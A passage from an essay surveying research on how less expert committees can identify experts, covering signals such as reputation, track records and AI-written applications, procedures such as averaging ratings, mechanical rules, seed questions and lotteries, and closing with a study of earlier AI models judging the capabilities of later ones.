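The ratings didn't predict performance well. No correlation between status and accuracy was statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion. Burgman and colleagues conclude that people can't identify the most accurate experts by status and can only find them by testing.

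This conclusion is slightly too strong. The average correlation between status and accuracy across the six workshops, weighted by size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion. No workshop had more than 25 people, so each was probably too small to detect a correlation of that size. A handful of questions is also a crude measure of what somebody knows, which lowers the observed correlation. The true figure could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. A correlation of 0.18 would make reputation about as useful as an unstructured interview.

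Another study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, compared 76 people who answered questions about natural resources. Their accuracy did not clearly differ by title, age, type of employer or whether anyone had previously asked them for expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated: the ranges they gave contained the right answer closer to as often as they said they would.

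Both studies involved people who already counted as experts, so this is another case of range restriction. They show that rank and reputation are weak signs of who knows the most when everyone has a relevant background, not that a medical degree is useless for telling doctors from quacks. Years of experience had the same weakness among employees.

A famous employer poses a different problem as a sign of expertise, because the employer may have caused the candidate's success. In *Productivity, Prominence, and the Effects of Academic Environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 early-career computer scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. They compared matched pairs of researchers to separate the effect of where people trained from the effect of where they worked. The prestige of a researcher's current department predicted how much she later published, but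 the prestige of where she trained did not. Both affected how often other scientists cited her. A university that hires someone from a top department because of her long publication list may therefore be disappointed, since she will no longer have some of what helped her produce it.

### Confidence

People tend to treat confidence, their own and others', as a sign of knowledge, and experiments partly support them. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people who had separately answered the same two-choice questions. For each question, he took the more confident partner's answer. This produced more correct answers than always relying on the better partner. But on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident partner was more likely to be wrong. People seem to have been more confident when they gave the answer most others would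 give. That answer is usually right in general knowledge but may not be in a specialised field.

Confidence is also easy to fake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that mock jurors lost more trust in a witness who turned out to be wrong if he had been confident. After such a mistake, a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one. So people can discount someone's confidence once they have seen him be confidently wrong. An interview panel can seldom do this, because it has to decide before it can check the candidate's predictions.

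### Ratings by the people served

When patients rate doctors or students rate teachers, many less expert people judge a more expert one. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used data on more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy to check whether such ratings identify good teachers. The academy suits this test because it assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses, and everyone who takes the same course sits the same exam.

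Professors whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get good ratings, but those students did worse, on average, in the more advanced courses that followed. Better-rated professors were therefore worse for later learning. Students of more experienced and more highly qualified professors got lower exam results at the time but better results afterwards. This is one of the few findings in favour of experience. Perhaps the less experienced professors taught closer to the exam, which students would notice and appreciate at once, whereas a deeper understanding of calculus only helps a year later.

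*Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reviewed studies that compared different sections of the same course. It found no significant correlation between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned. Earlier reviews had found a correlation, but it came mostly from small studies, and larger studies showed little or none.

Ratings should work better when clients can see the result that matters. Guerrero gives the example of ten friends who have used the same mechanic for years and always had their cars fixed in one visit. They know whether the problem came back, whereas a student rating her calculus teacher doesn't know how much she would have learnt from somebody else.

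### Reading a track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, but the record has to be long. Suppose one forecaster is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and another on 70%. After ten questions each, the better one will be ahead only about 70% of the time, if we count half of the ties in her favour. It takes about a hundred questions each to raise this to 95%. A head of department may make only a few important decisions in a decade, which would be too few to compare candidates reliably in this way.

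The candidates also need to have attempted similar tasks. The following invented example shows how misleading a record can be when they haven't.

| | Survival, easy operations | Survival, hard operations | Share of operations that are easy | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 98% | 88% | 20% | 90% |
| Surgeon B | 96% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

A surgeon can be better than a colleague at both easy and hard operations and still have a worse overall record, because other doctors send her the difficult patients. Correcting for this requires knowing which operations are hard, and a non-expert may have to ask a surgeon.

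Guerrero adds that many records don't exist, or exist only in a form the experts themselves have tidied up. Some fields are too new to have records, or have no agreed idea of success. He suggests also looking at an expert's record of integrity. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether someone has faked data, misrepresented opponents, repeated a refuted claim without answering the refutation, or offered opinions for hire. This is evidence about honesty, but an honest surgeon may still be a poor one. Guerrero proposes a public database of both kinds of record, although he admits it would be hard to keep neutral and accurate.

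Even complete and correctly scored records can lead a community astray. Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists who try to work out how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some more accurately than others. She also forecasts the next toss, and her track record is the average of

**1 − (forecast − result)²**

where the result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A forecast of 30% heads earns 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads. Everybody can see everybody's record.

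Huang compared two versions. In one, the scientists used the records only to judge who was reliable. In the other, they also moved their own beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records. The second community formed less accurate beliefs and was worse at recognising its most accurate members, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few people. Early on, the best record may belong to someone who has been lucky. A hospital board that reads surgeons' records avoids most of this problem, because reading them doesn't change how the surgeons operate. A scientific field may not avoid it, because its leading members influence the people who assess them.

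### Measures that need no answer key

When nobody can score the candidates' past answers, a chooser can still look for patterns in them. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, start from the idea that an expert should respond differently to different cases and in the same way to the same case. Their measure, which also bears the name of the statistician William Cochran, divides discrimination by inconsistency:

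**ratio = r × variance of the average ratings of different cases / average variance of repeated ratings of the same case**

where *r* is the number of times the candidate rates each case. Suppose two doctors look at three scans, twice each, and rate the risk of cancer from 0 to 100.

| | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 20, 24 | 48, 52 | 76, 80 | 196 |
| Second doctor | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 1 |

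The second doctor's ratings of a single scan vary so much that the differences between scans mean little. But the first doctor might be rating the scans by the patient's age. Anyone who applies a bad rule consistently gets a high ratio, so a low ratio is good evidence against a candidate, while a high one is only weak evidence in favour. The repeated cases also have to be hard to recognise, or the doctor may remember her first answer.

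Another approach is to see how often a candidate agrees with other judges. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, the candidate is right with probability *p*, and the others are right with an average probability of *m*. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will agree with them at a rate of

**½ + 2(p − ½)(m − ½)**

A candidate's agreement with other people can be a sign of expertise, and a committee can measure it without knowing the right answers. If the others are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a candidate who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 66% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. *How to Detect High-Performing Individuals and Groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) found that this kind of similarity identified the more accurate people in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge.

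The method ranks worse candidates above better ones when most people are wrong. If the others are right only 40% of the time, the excellent candidate agrees with them on 42% of questions and the mediocre one on 48%. The method also fails when judges make the same errors. In Barnett's example, the millions who watch the chicken's strut always agree with each other. If Dawn's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, she agrees with them on only 82% of chickens and appears to be the worst judge, though she is as accurate as the others.

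*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method meant to find the right answer even when the majority is wrong. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but can guess that others will get it wrong. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it.

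Suppose the correct answer to a question is no, but 60% of people say yes and predict that 80% will say yes, while 40% say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 76% yes and 24% no. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted, which is "no" because 40% chose it. Across several hundred questions, including medical diagnoses and artwork prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. The rule selects answers, but a committee could presumably also use it to look for candidates who often give the surprisingly popular answer.

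The rule works because informed people know something about the uninformed majority. A misguided minority can have the same advantage. Suppose 15% of people believe the moon landings were faked and predict that 10% of people will say so, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is just under 6%, so the conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it.

### When a sign becomes cheap to fake

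Many signs work only because they cost effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly signal can separate strong candidates from weak ones. It needs

**cost to a strong candidate < benefit of sending the signal < cost to a weak candidate**

Suppose a carefully tailored application letter is worth $5 to any applicant who sends one. If writing it takes a strong applicant $2 worth of effort and a weak one $8, only the strong applicant will write one, so the employer learns something from receiving the letter even if its contents are of no interest. If a machine writes it for free, both applicants will send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by who sent a letter.

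In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. A language model scored each application from 0 to 18 on how well it addressed the particular job. In the table, "before" means up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and "after" means from late March 2024 onwards.

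| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Before language models, employers would rightly pay noticeably more for someone who had written a tailored application, because people with better applications did better work. After language models arrived, applications no longer predicted how well someone would work, though employers still gave them some weight.

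The applications' scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted good work. The time an applicant spent reading the job description and writing the application still predicted it almost as strongly as before, but employers couldn't see how much time each applicant had spent. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, employers could still learn something about ability from other signs.

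Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared how employers on the same website responded to applications in the months before and after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored application and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and by more among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Applicants who wrote their own letters were affected too, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with AI. The link between a worker's reputation on the website and replies strengthened by 22%.

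Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, which is more reassuring than the simulation. But their data cover only the first five months after the tool appeared, and completing a job is a low standard. The move towards reputation also hurts talented newcomers, which these totals might not show. Newcomers have no reputation, and a well-written letter used to be one of the few ways they could show their ability.

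Publication lists also became a less reliable sign of expertise when predatory journals appeared, and the Italian evaluators with weak research records sometimes rewarded candidates for publishing in them. A sign stays reliable longer when faking it is as hard as acquiring the skill. For example, a mechanic who can't fix cars would find it difficult to hide that for years.

| Sign | Evidence | When it fails |
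|---|---|---|
| Winning an argument | Mostly philosophical | The expert has had coaching, or nobody argues back |
| Interests | 38% against 5% unfavourable conclusions in cancer drug studies | Every candidate has the same stake, or the whole field is biased |
| Agreement among experts | Strong in theory if opinions are independent | Experts copy each other or use the same method |
| Credentials, rank and experience | Little use for ranking people who are already experts | Institutions are lax or fake |
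| Reputation among peers | Validity of roughly 0.18 in six workshops | Peers go by seniority |
| Institutional prestige | Current workplace raises output | The candidate leaves the workplace behind |
| Confidence | Often picks the better of two answers | Most people are wrong, or the candidate is bluffing |
| Ratings by those served | No clear link with how much students learn | Clients can't see the result that matters |
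| Track record | Potentially the best sign | The record is short, the tasks differ, or outsiders can't score it |
| Discrimination and consistency | Exposes erratic judges | The judge consistently applies a bad rule |
| Similarity to other judges | Worked in medicine, forecasting and general knowledge | Most judges are wrong or share their errors |
| Surprisingly popular answers | About a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote | A mistaken minority knows that it is a minority |
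| Tailored applications | Predicted good work before language models, but not after | Anyone can produce one at no cost |

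## Which procedures help a less expert committee choose well?

A committee with only weak signs of expertise to go on can still do better by changing how it combines its members' opinions, testing the experts, letting someone else choose, or making the choice easy to undo. Each of these takes some skill, but less than judging a surgeon's or physicist's work.

### Averaging separate ratings

The cheapest procedure is for every member to rate the candidates alone and write the ratings down before anyone speaks. The chair then averages them. Each rating mixes some truth with a lot of error, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula that Hogarth published in 1978 for the validity of an average of *k* judges:

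**validity of the average = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)**

Here *v* is the validity of one judge and *r* is the correlation between two judges' ratings. If both are 0.3, the average of five judges' ratings has a validity of 0.45. For a committee choosing among ten candidates, the expected gain rises from 0.46 standard deviations with one judge to 0.70 with five. Each additional judge adds less. Ten judges raise the validity to 0.49, and it cannot exceed *v*/√*r*, or 0.55, however many judges there are.

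The ceiling comes from errors that the judges share. Suppose each judge's ratings have a variance of 1. A validity of 0.3 means that the candidates' real ability accounts for 0.3², or 0.09, of that variance. The judges have 0.30 of the variance in common, so the other 0.21 of this shared part must be error they all make, perhaps because they all admire the same university. The remaining 0.70 is each judge's own error. Averaging five judges' ratings cuts the 0.70 to 0.14, but adding judges doesn't reduce the 0.21.

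Experts often agree closely. In studies that Broomell and Budescu cite, the correlation between experts' judgments was 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At a correlation of 0.8, any number of judges provides at most as much information as 1.25 independent ones. Grant reviewers disagree much more, so funders have more to gain from adding reviewers.

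Adding a weaker judge who thinks differently can therefore help. If two judges each have a validity of 0.3 and their ratings correlate 0.6, the average of their ratings has a validity of 0.34. Replacing one of them with a judge whose validity is only 0.2 gives the same result if the correlation falls to 0.1.

Discussion before rating can undo much of the benefit. In the NIH experiment that Carnes and Pier describe, discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67. At that correlation, the average rating of five judges who each have a validity of 0.3 has a validity of only 0.35. The discussion would have to raise each member's own validity to about 0.39 to make up for the lost independence. It might do so if one member knows something important, but she can also share it after everyone has written down their first ratings.

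Averaging is less safe when the experts estimate quantities that have no upper limit. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 expert panels whose questions had known answers. Averaging the experts' estimates was barely more accurate than picking an expert at random, and larger panels did no better. One average was wrong by eight orders of magnitude, and a few errors that large outweigh everything else. Such errors are impossible on a scale from 0 to 10, so the problem matters more to a board estimating the cost of a new hospital than to one rating surgeons.

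### Adding up the scores by a rule

Most committees have several kinds of information about each candidate and talk until they reach an overall view. They could instead agree on a rule in advance and apply it to every candidate. In a simple example from Neumann et al. (2021), a test score, a grade and an interview rating are added up with equal weights.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) reviewed 17 studies that compared rules with expert judgement. The experts had at least as much information as the rules, and often more.

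| Outcome | Validity of a rule | Validity of experts' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These experts knew the jobs and the organisations, so ignorance of the work doesn't explain why they did worse. Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it, because they give the same fact more weight for one candidate than for another. If an exam and an interview each have a validity of 0.3 and their scores are unrelated, adding the two scores gives a validity of 0.42. Someone who goes by the exam for some candidates and the interview for others, with no good reason for switching, gets a validity of only 0.3.

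Researchers have built rules from experts' past judgements by working out how much weight an expert gives each fact on average. Such a rule consistently predicts better than the expert it is based on. A committee could therefore improve its choices without learning anything new about the field.

Kuncel and colleagues argue that experts' judgements contain little or no predictive information beyond what a rule already uses, in answer to the usual objection that a rule can't account for unusual circumstances, such as an illness that lowered a candidate's grades. Similarly, the hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues did worse when they overruled a test. A committee making a one-off appointment has less reason to trust a rule. If it believes it can see something the rule misses, it can add its overall impression as one more score with a fixed weight.

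The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The job performance figures come from nine fairly small samples, and the rule's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for overfitting.

Somebody still has to decide what goes into the rule. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or averaging several experts' suggestions. The weights needn't be exact, since a rule still works well unless it counts a strength against a candidate.

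### Asking questions with known answers

A committee that can't judge expertise can still mark a test if it has the answers. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from the 1980s, uses such a test to decide how much weight to give each member of an expert panel. The experts answer about ten "seed questions" from their own field. The organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest asking in November about vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December.

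For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her range, 45% between its lower end and her middle estimate, 45% between that and the upper end, and 5% above. The model measures how far she is from this pattern with

**2M × Σ s ln(s/p)**

where *M* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and *p* is the share that should have. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Statisticians find it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose ranges miss six answers out of ten, three on each side, gets 15.0, which bad luck would produce only about twice in a thousand tests.

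An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how much her estimates differ from an even spread of probability over all plausible values. The model multiplies the calibration and information scores and weights each expert in proportion to the product. In this invented example, the answers are percentages, and those that fall outside an expert's ranges are above them as often as below.

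| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Calibration | Typical range | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.83 | 30–70% | 0.55 | 79% |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 40–60% | 1.15 | 20% |
| C | 6 | 0.002 | 40–60% | 1.15 | 0.4% |

Cooke designed the weights to depend far more on calibration than on information, so confident experts who are often wrong lose nearly all their influence. The standard version gives no weight at all to anyone below a calibration cutoff.

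The scores do seem to reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers beat students on both scores on technical questions. Poor calibration is also common among experts, so the test can identify many weak ones. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05.

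Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights help with new questions. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the panel's combined estimates on the rest. The weighted estimates scored better than equal-weight ones in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The weighted estimates were somewhat less well calibrated but about twice as informative.

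Critics had found weaker results by leaving out one question at a time. Clemen found that weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, and Lin and Cheng found no significant advantage across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got wrong raises her weight in the forecast for that question. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the weighted forecast gives that tail only a 32% chance.

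Colson and Cooke's test has a weakness too, because it judges the combined estimates by Cooke's own scores. The material flow paper criticizes earlier tests for the same reason. But weighting also does well when judged simply by how far the estimates were from the true values. Cooke reports that in 49 panels, the weighted middle estimates were off by 2.2 times the true value on average, compared with 3.8 times for equal weights.

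The more serious problem is the small number of questions. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Hanea and Nane accept that small differences in the scores mean little, and recommend at least 15 questions when time allows. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 questions in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), the cutoff left almost all the weight on one or two experts, whose estimates on new questions were little or no better than an equally weighted average. Without the cutoff, the error was 13 to 19% lower than with equal weights, so the test is better at identifying bad experts than at finding the best one.

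A hiring committee could put seed questions to the candidates, but Cooke designed the model to weight estimates, not to fill jobs. A surgeon may know how often an operation causes complications and still operate clumsily. The committee would also need help writing the questions. Hanea and Nane advise consulting a couple of specialists, who then can't be among the experts tested.

### A few good judges

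In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named the economist with the best forecasts of the previous six months from a panel of about 50. Over the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, uses this case to argue for averaging the estimates of the few judges with the best records instead of relying on the top one.

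The comparison of these strategies used about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists and 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people. The table shows how much smaller each strategy's error was than an average judge's.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the best overall record | 25% | 10% |
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Average of the best few (2 to 10) | 42% | 24% |

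Averaging the best few judges clearly beats relying on the best one. The advantage over averaging everyone is smaller and depends on how many judges are included. When judges were selected by their overall records, it took seven in the laboratory data and six in the economic data to do significantly better than the average of everyone. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* also found that averages of correlation estimates improved most when they included only the experts who did particularly well individually.

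Relying on a small group of the better judges suits choosers with limited expertise. Mannes and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people can often identify the better members of a group but not its best member, and choosing a small group requires only the first ability. Hogarth's formula shows how much this can help. If judges' ratings correlate 0.3 with one another, three judges who each have a validity of 0.4 reach a combined validity of 0.55, the most that any number of judges with a validity of 0.3 could achieve.

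People don't readily see why averaging helps. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about five forecasters whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Most thought the average forecast would be off by 30, as if errors never cancelled. In another experiment, students who could follow either one economist or the average of all 11 chose a single economist 80% of the time. When they could also average a few economists, they did so in 59% of their choices and made slightly smaller errors. But only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11.

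It is hard to find out who judges well. A large research funder could keep its reviewers' scores and compare them with what the projects later achieved. But a hospital that appoints a heart surgeon every few years will never have enough cases to learn which board members judge well, so it would do better to average all their scores.

### Letting outsiders choose

That hospital could also ask heart surgeons from elsewhere to make the choice or advise on it. But then the board has to choose those surgeons, or choose someone to choose them, and so on. Brewer's juror faced the same regress.

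Each added adviser can help even if the board judges badly. In the earlier example of a line of choosers, the weak first chooser's picks had an average ability of 0.31, and the people they picked in turn averaged 0.51. A board that judges as badly as the first chooser would therefore get a better surgeon, on average, by picking an adviser and letting the adviser pick the surgeon. Adding a second adviser would raise the average only to 0.54. The regress never ends in principle, but going beyond one or two advisers would add little.

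Mistakes in choosing an adviser also matter less than mistakes in choosing an employee. A board that wants the best surgeon it can get may have to choose between five excellent ones, but an adviser only has to be good enough to tell them apart, and the board can average the ratings of several advisers. It can also check that each adviser has done the operation many times and has nothing to gain from the appointment.

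Delegating the choice to experts fails when their whole field is unsound. Bitemark examiners asked to choose a better bitemark examiner will only choose someone other examiners admire. Delegation can also fail when the experts are close to the candidates, as in the Spanish promotions where candidates' supervisors and co-authors sat on the committee. Drawing the advisers by lot from everyone who meets a standard, as Italy does, makes it harder to arrange the result in advance. The board still has to set the standard, but it can do that once, with advice, rather than for each appointment.

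### Trying people out

A trial period lets the chooser see how someone performs instead of having to predict it. The formula for averaging judges shows how quickly even weak monthly evidence adds up. Suppose a surgeon's results in one month correlate only 0.3 with her real ability, because luck plays such a large part. If luck in one month is unrelated to luck in the next, her results in any two months correlate only 0.3², or 0.09, with each other. A full year of results then correlates 0.74 with her ability, and the correlation approaches 1 as more months are added.

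A board that knew nothing about surgery could appoint an applicant at random, keep her if her first year was better than average, and otherwise start again. This would take two attempts on average. The surgeon it kept would be 0.59 standard deviations better than the typical applicant, about as good as the one a committee with a validity of 0.38 would pick from ten applicants.

Trying out a surgeon puts patients at risk, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If colleagues keep sending the new surgeon their hardest cases, the same error recurs every month and again limits how accurate the assessment can be. A supervisor who can't judge surgery will also repeat his own mistakes in each monthly report. A trial works best when results are quick and visible to anyone, and failures do little damage. A call centre meets these conditions, but a research institute may wait ten years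 to learn whether a scientist's idea was good.

Trials also change who applies. A surgeon with a secure post elsewhere may refuse to leave it for a year's probation, while someone without a job has no post to give up. Paying candidates to do a piece of real work before the appointment avoids some of this problem, because they can do it without resigning.

The committee must also be willing to end an appointment that isn't working. It can make this easier by deciding at the start, before anyone has become a friend or has a reputation to protect, what results would end the appointment.

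### Drawing lots

When a committee cannot tell the remaining candidates apart, it can choose among them at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the research funders that have done this. Most funders using lotteries reject the proposals below a quality threshold and choose at random among the rest. The USENIX Security conference has also allocated long talks at random among its accepted papers. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved special presentations, so allocating talks at random probably loses little.

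A lottery loses more of the gain from review when more proposals enter it. Suppose a funder can afford a fifth of its proposals and reviewers' scores follow a bell curve. If it funds the top fifth, their average score will be 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. If it draws lots among the top 40%, the average falls to 0.97, and the funder loses 31% of the gain from review. If it funds the top 15% outright and draws lots for the remaining places among the next 10%, the average is 1.38 and the loss is less than 2%. These percentage losses are the same however valid the scores are.

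A lottery among only the borderline proposals loses almost no information, whereas one that includes a wider range of proposals ignores useful information. *A Principled Approach* similarly objects to simple threshold lotteries because a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. A funder can avoid this by limiting the lottery to proposals whose scores are too close to separate. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites work on such a system for the Swiss National Science Foundation. The system combines a statistical ranking with a lottery at the funding line.

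Funders have continued to experiment with lotteries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries* also cites a 2026 account of partial randomisation by Formas, the Swedish research council for sustainable development, and a study of a German funding line that drew lots before peer review. The German lottery was associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated economic cost. Neither result shows whether the research was better or worse.

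A funder that intends to hold a wide lottery anyway should hold it before review, because this can achieve the same average score with less reviewing. Suppose the funder in the example discards half the proposals at random, reviews the rest and funds the best 40% of those. The average score is 0.97, the same as if it had reviewed every proposal and drawn lots among the top 40%, but it reviews only half as many proposals.

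### Which procedure for which failure?

The table sets these procedures against the three ways to choose badly: inability, wrong values and unwillingness.

| Procedure | Can't tell who is better | Values the wrong quality | Doesn't want the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Helps if errors differ | No help if all members agree | Dilutes one jealous member |
| Fixed rule | Helps | Repeats the mistake, but openly | Makes exceptions visible |
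| Seed questions | Exposes bad experts | Little help | Makes a bad choice harder to excuse |
| A few good judges | Helps if records exist | Depends on how the records define success | Helps if the judges have no stake |
| Outsiders | Helps if the field is sound | Helps if they know what the job needs | Helps most |
| Trial period | Helps if results are visible | Helps if the board looks at the right results | May make it worse |
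| Lottery | Saves effort, adds no insight | No help above the threshold | Protects borderline candidates |

Of the reasons committees choose badly, inability to judge the candidates has the most remedies. A hospital that is hiring a heart surgeon and has none on staff should probably start by having several outside advisers rate the candidates separately, then add up their scores by a rule. The board can then use the advisers' knowledge without having to weigh their arguments.

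Wrong values are harder to correct, because the committee doesn't see them as a mistake. If all five members of a board rank surgeons by their publications, their ratings correlate perfectly and five members are no better than one. A fixed rule would apply the same preference to every candidate, but to write it the board has to state how much publications count, and an outside surgeon or a patients' group can then object. The board can also check the weights against how its earlier appointments turned out, as long as it measures that by patients' recovery rather than further publications.

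When a committee doesn't want the best candidate, the people with something to lose shouldn't control the decision. The other four members of a panel of five can outweigh one jealous member, and taking the median rating instead of the average limits the effect of an extreme score. Neither helps if the whole department feels threatened. A trial period can even add to the threat, because it produces clear evidence that the newcomer is better than the people who hired her, and those same people may be reporting on her progress. A department like that is unlikely to adopt any of these procedures voluntarily, so a dean or an owner would have to impose them.

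## Can weaker judges tell which AI system is better?

Experiments with AI can measure how a judge's validity changes as the expertise gap grows. Researchers can show a weak language model thousands of answers from stronger ones, without saying which system wrote each answer, and compare its verdicts with how the systems do on harder tasks. Studies of human committees have hardly been able to measure this, since a hospital, for example, can't repeat the same appointment a thousand times to see how often a less able committee would pick the same surgeon.

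### Earlier models judging later ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems. Once all the good systems solve nearly every task, their scores no longer show which is best. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether a judge could still tell which system was best from how each one solved the tasks.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They picked tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, then collected correct solutions to those tasks from models of the next half-year. One of the three earlier models acted as judge. They showed it everything a model had written, including its reasoning and its use of software tools, but never a wrong solution, so the judge couldn't just count mistakes. They measured the models' real ability separately,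 on harder tasks.

The judges assessed models in two ways. In absolute scoring, the judge reads one solution and rates the model behind it from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two solutions to the same task and picks the one from the more capable model. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, to offset any bias towards the solution that comes first.

A single verdict is worth little. But the researchers already knew how capable the earlier models were, so they could have the judge compare those with one another and see how its preferences varied with the difference in ability. In simplified form, they then placed each new model with

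**new model's ability = earlier model's ability + ln(wins/losses) / sensitivity**

where wins and losses are the judge's verdicts for and against the new model, and the sensitivity is how much ln(wins/losses) rises for each unit of difference in ability. Suppose the judge prefers the better of two earlier models 62% of the time when they are one unit apart. If it prefers a new model to an earlier one 73% of the time, the new model is probably about two units better. A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can therefore still give a good estimate after a hundred tasks.

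The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the measured ability of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. For scale, the weakest and strongest late-2025 models were about two units apart in coding.

| Method | Average squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume each new model equals the average earlier one | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 | 1.00 |
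| Statistics such as length and word choice | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Pairwise judging more than halved the typical error, while absolute scoring barely improved on the crude assumption in the first row. In one physics example, the judge gave two models' solutions the same score of 6, but when it saw them together, it preferred the stronger model's solution whichever came first. Kruger and Dunning's weak markers were also better at ranking papers than at estimating their scores.

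The judge preferred that solution for its fuller derivation and didn't notice that the derivation included a mistake. Developers could exploit such a preference by training a mediocre model to write out more steps. But length and word choice alone predicted ability much less well than the judge did, so the judge must usually have been responding to something more.

By the study's estimates, six of the eight early-2026 models were better at coding than the model that judged them. The average squared error for that group was 0.11, compared with 1.64 for the crude assumption. The errors did not grow as the new models' lead over the best earlier model increased. This is strong evidence against Plato's view that only a fellow craftsman can judge a craftsman, although these judges were at least competent programmers.

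The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is. New models are usually better than old ones, so anyone could beat the first row by guessing a bit higher. The judges also learned most from tasks that some weaker models fail. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the comparison had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% to 49% of the crude assumption's error, and in science pairwise judging was no better than the crude assumption.

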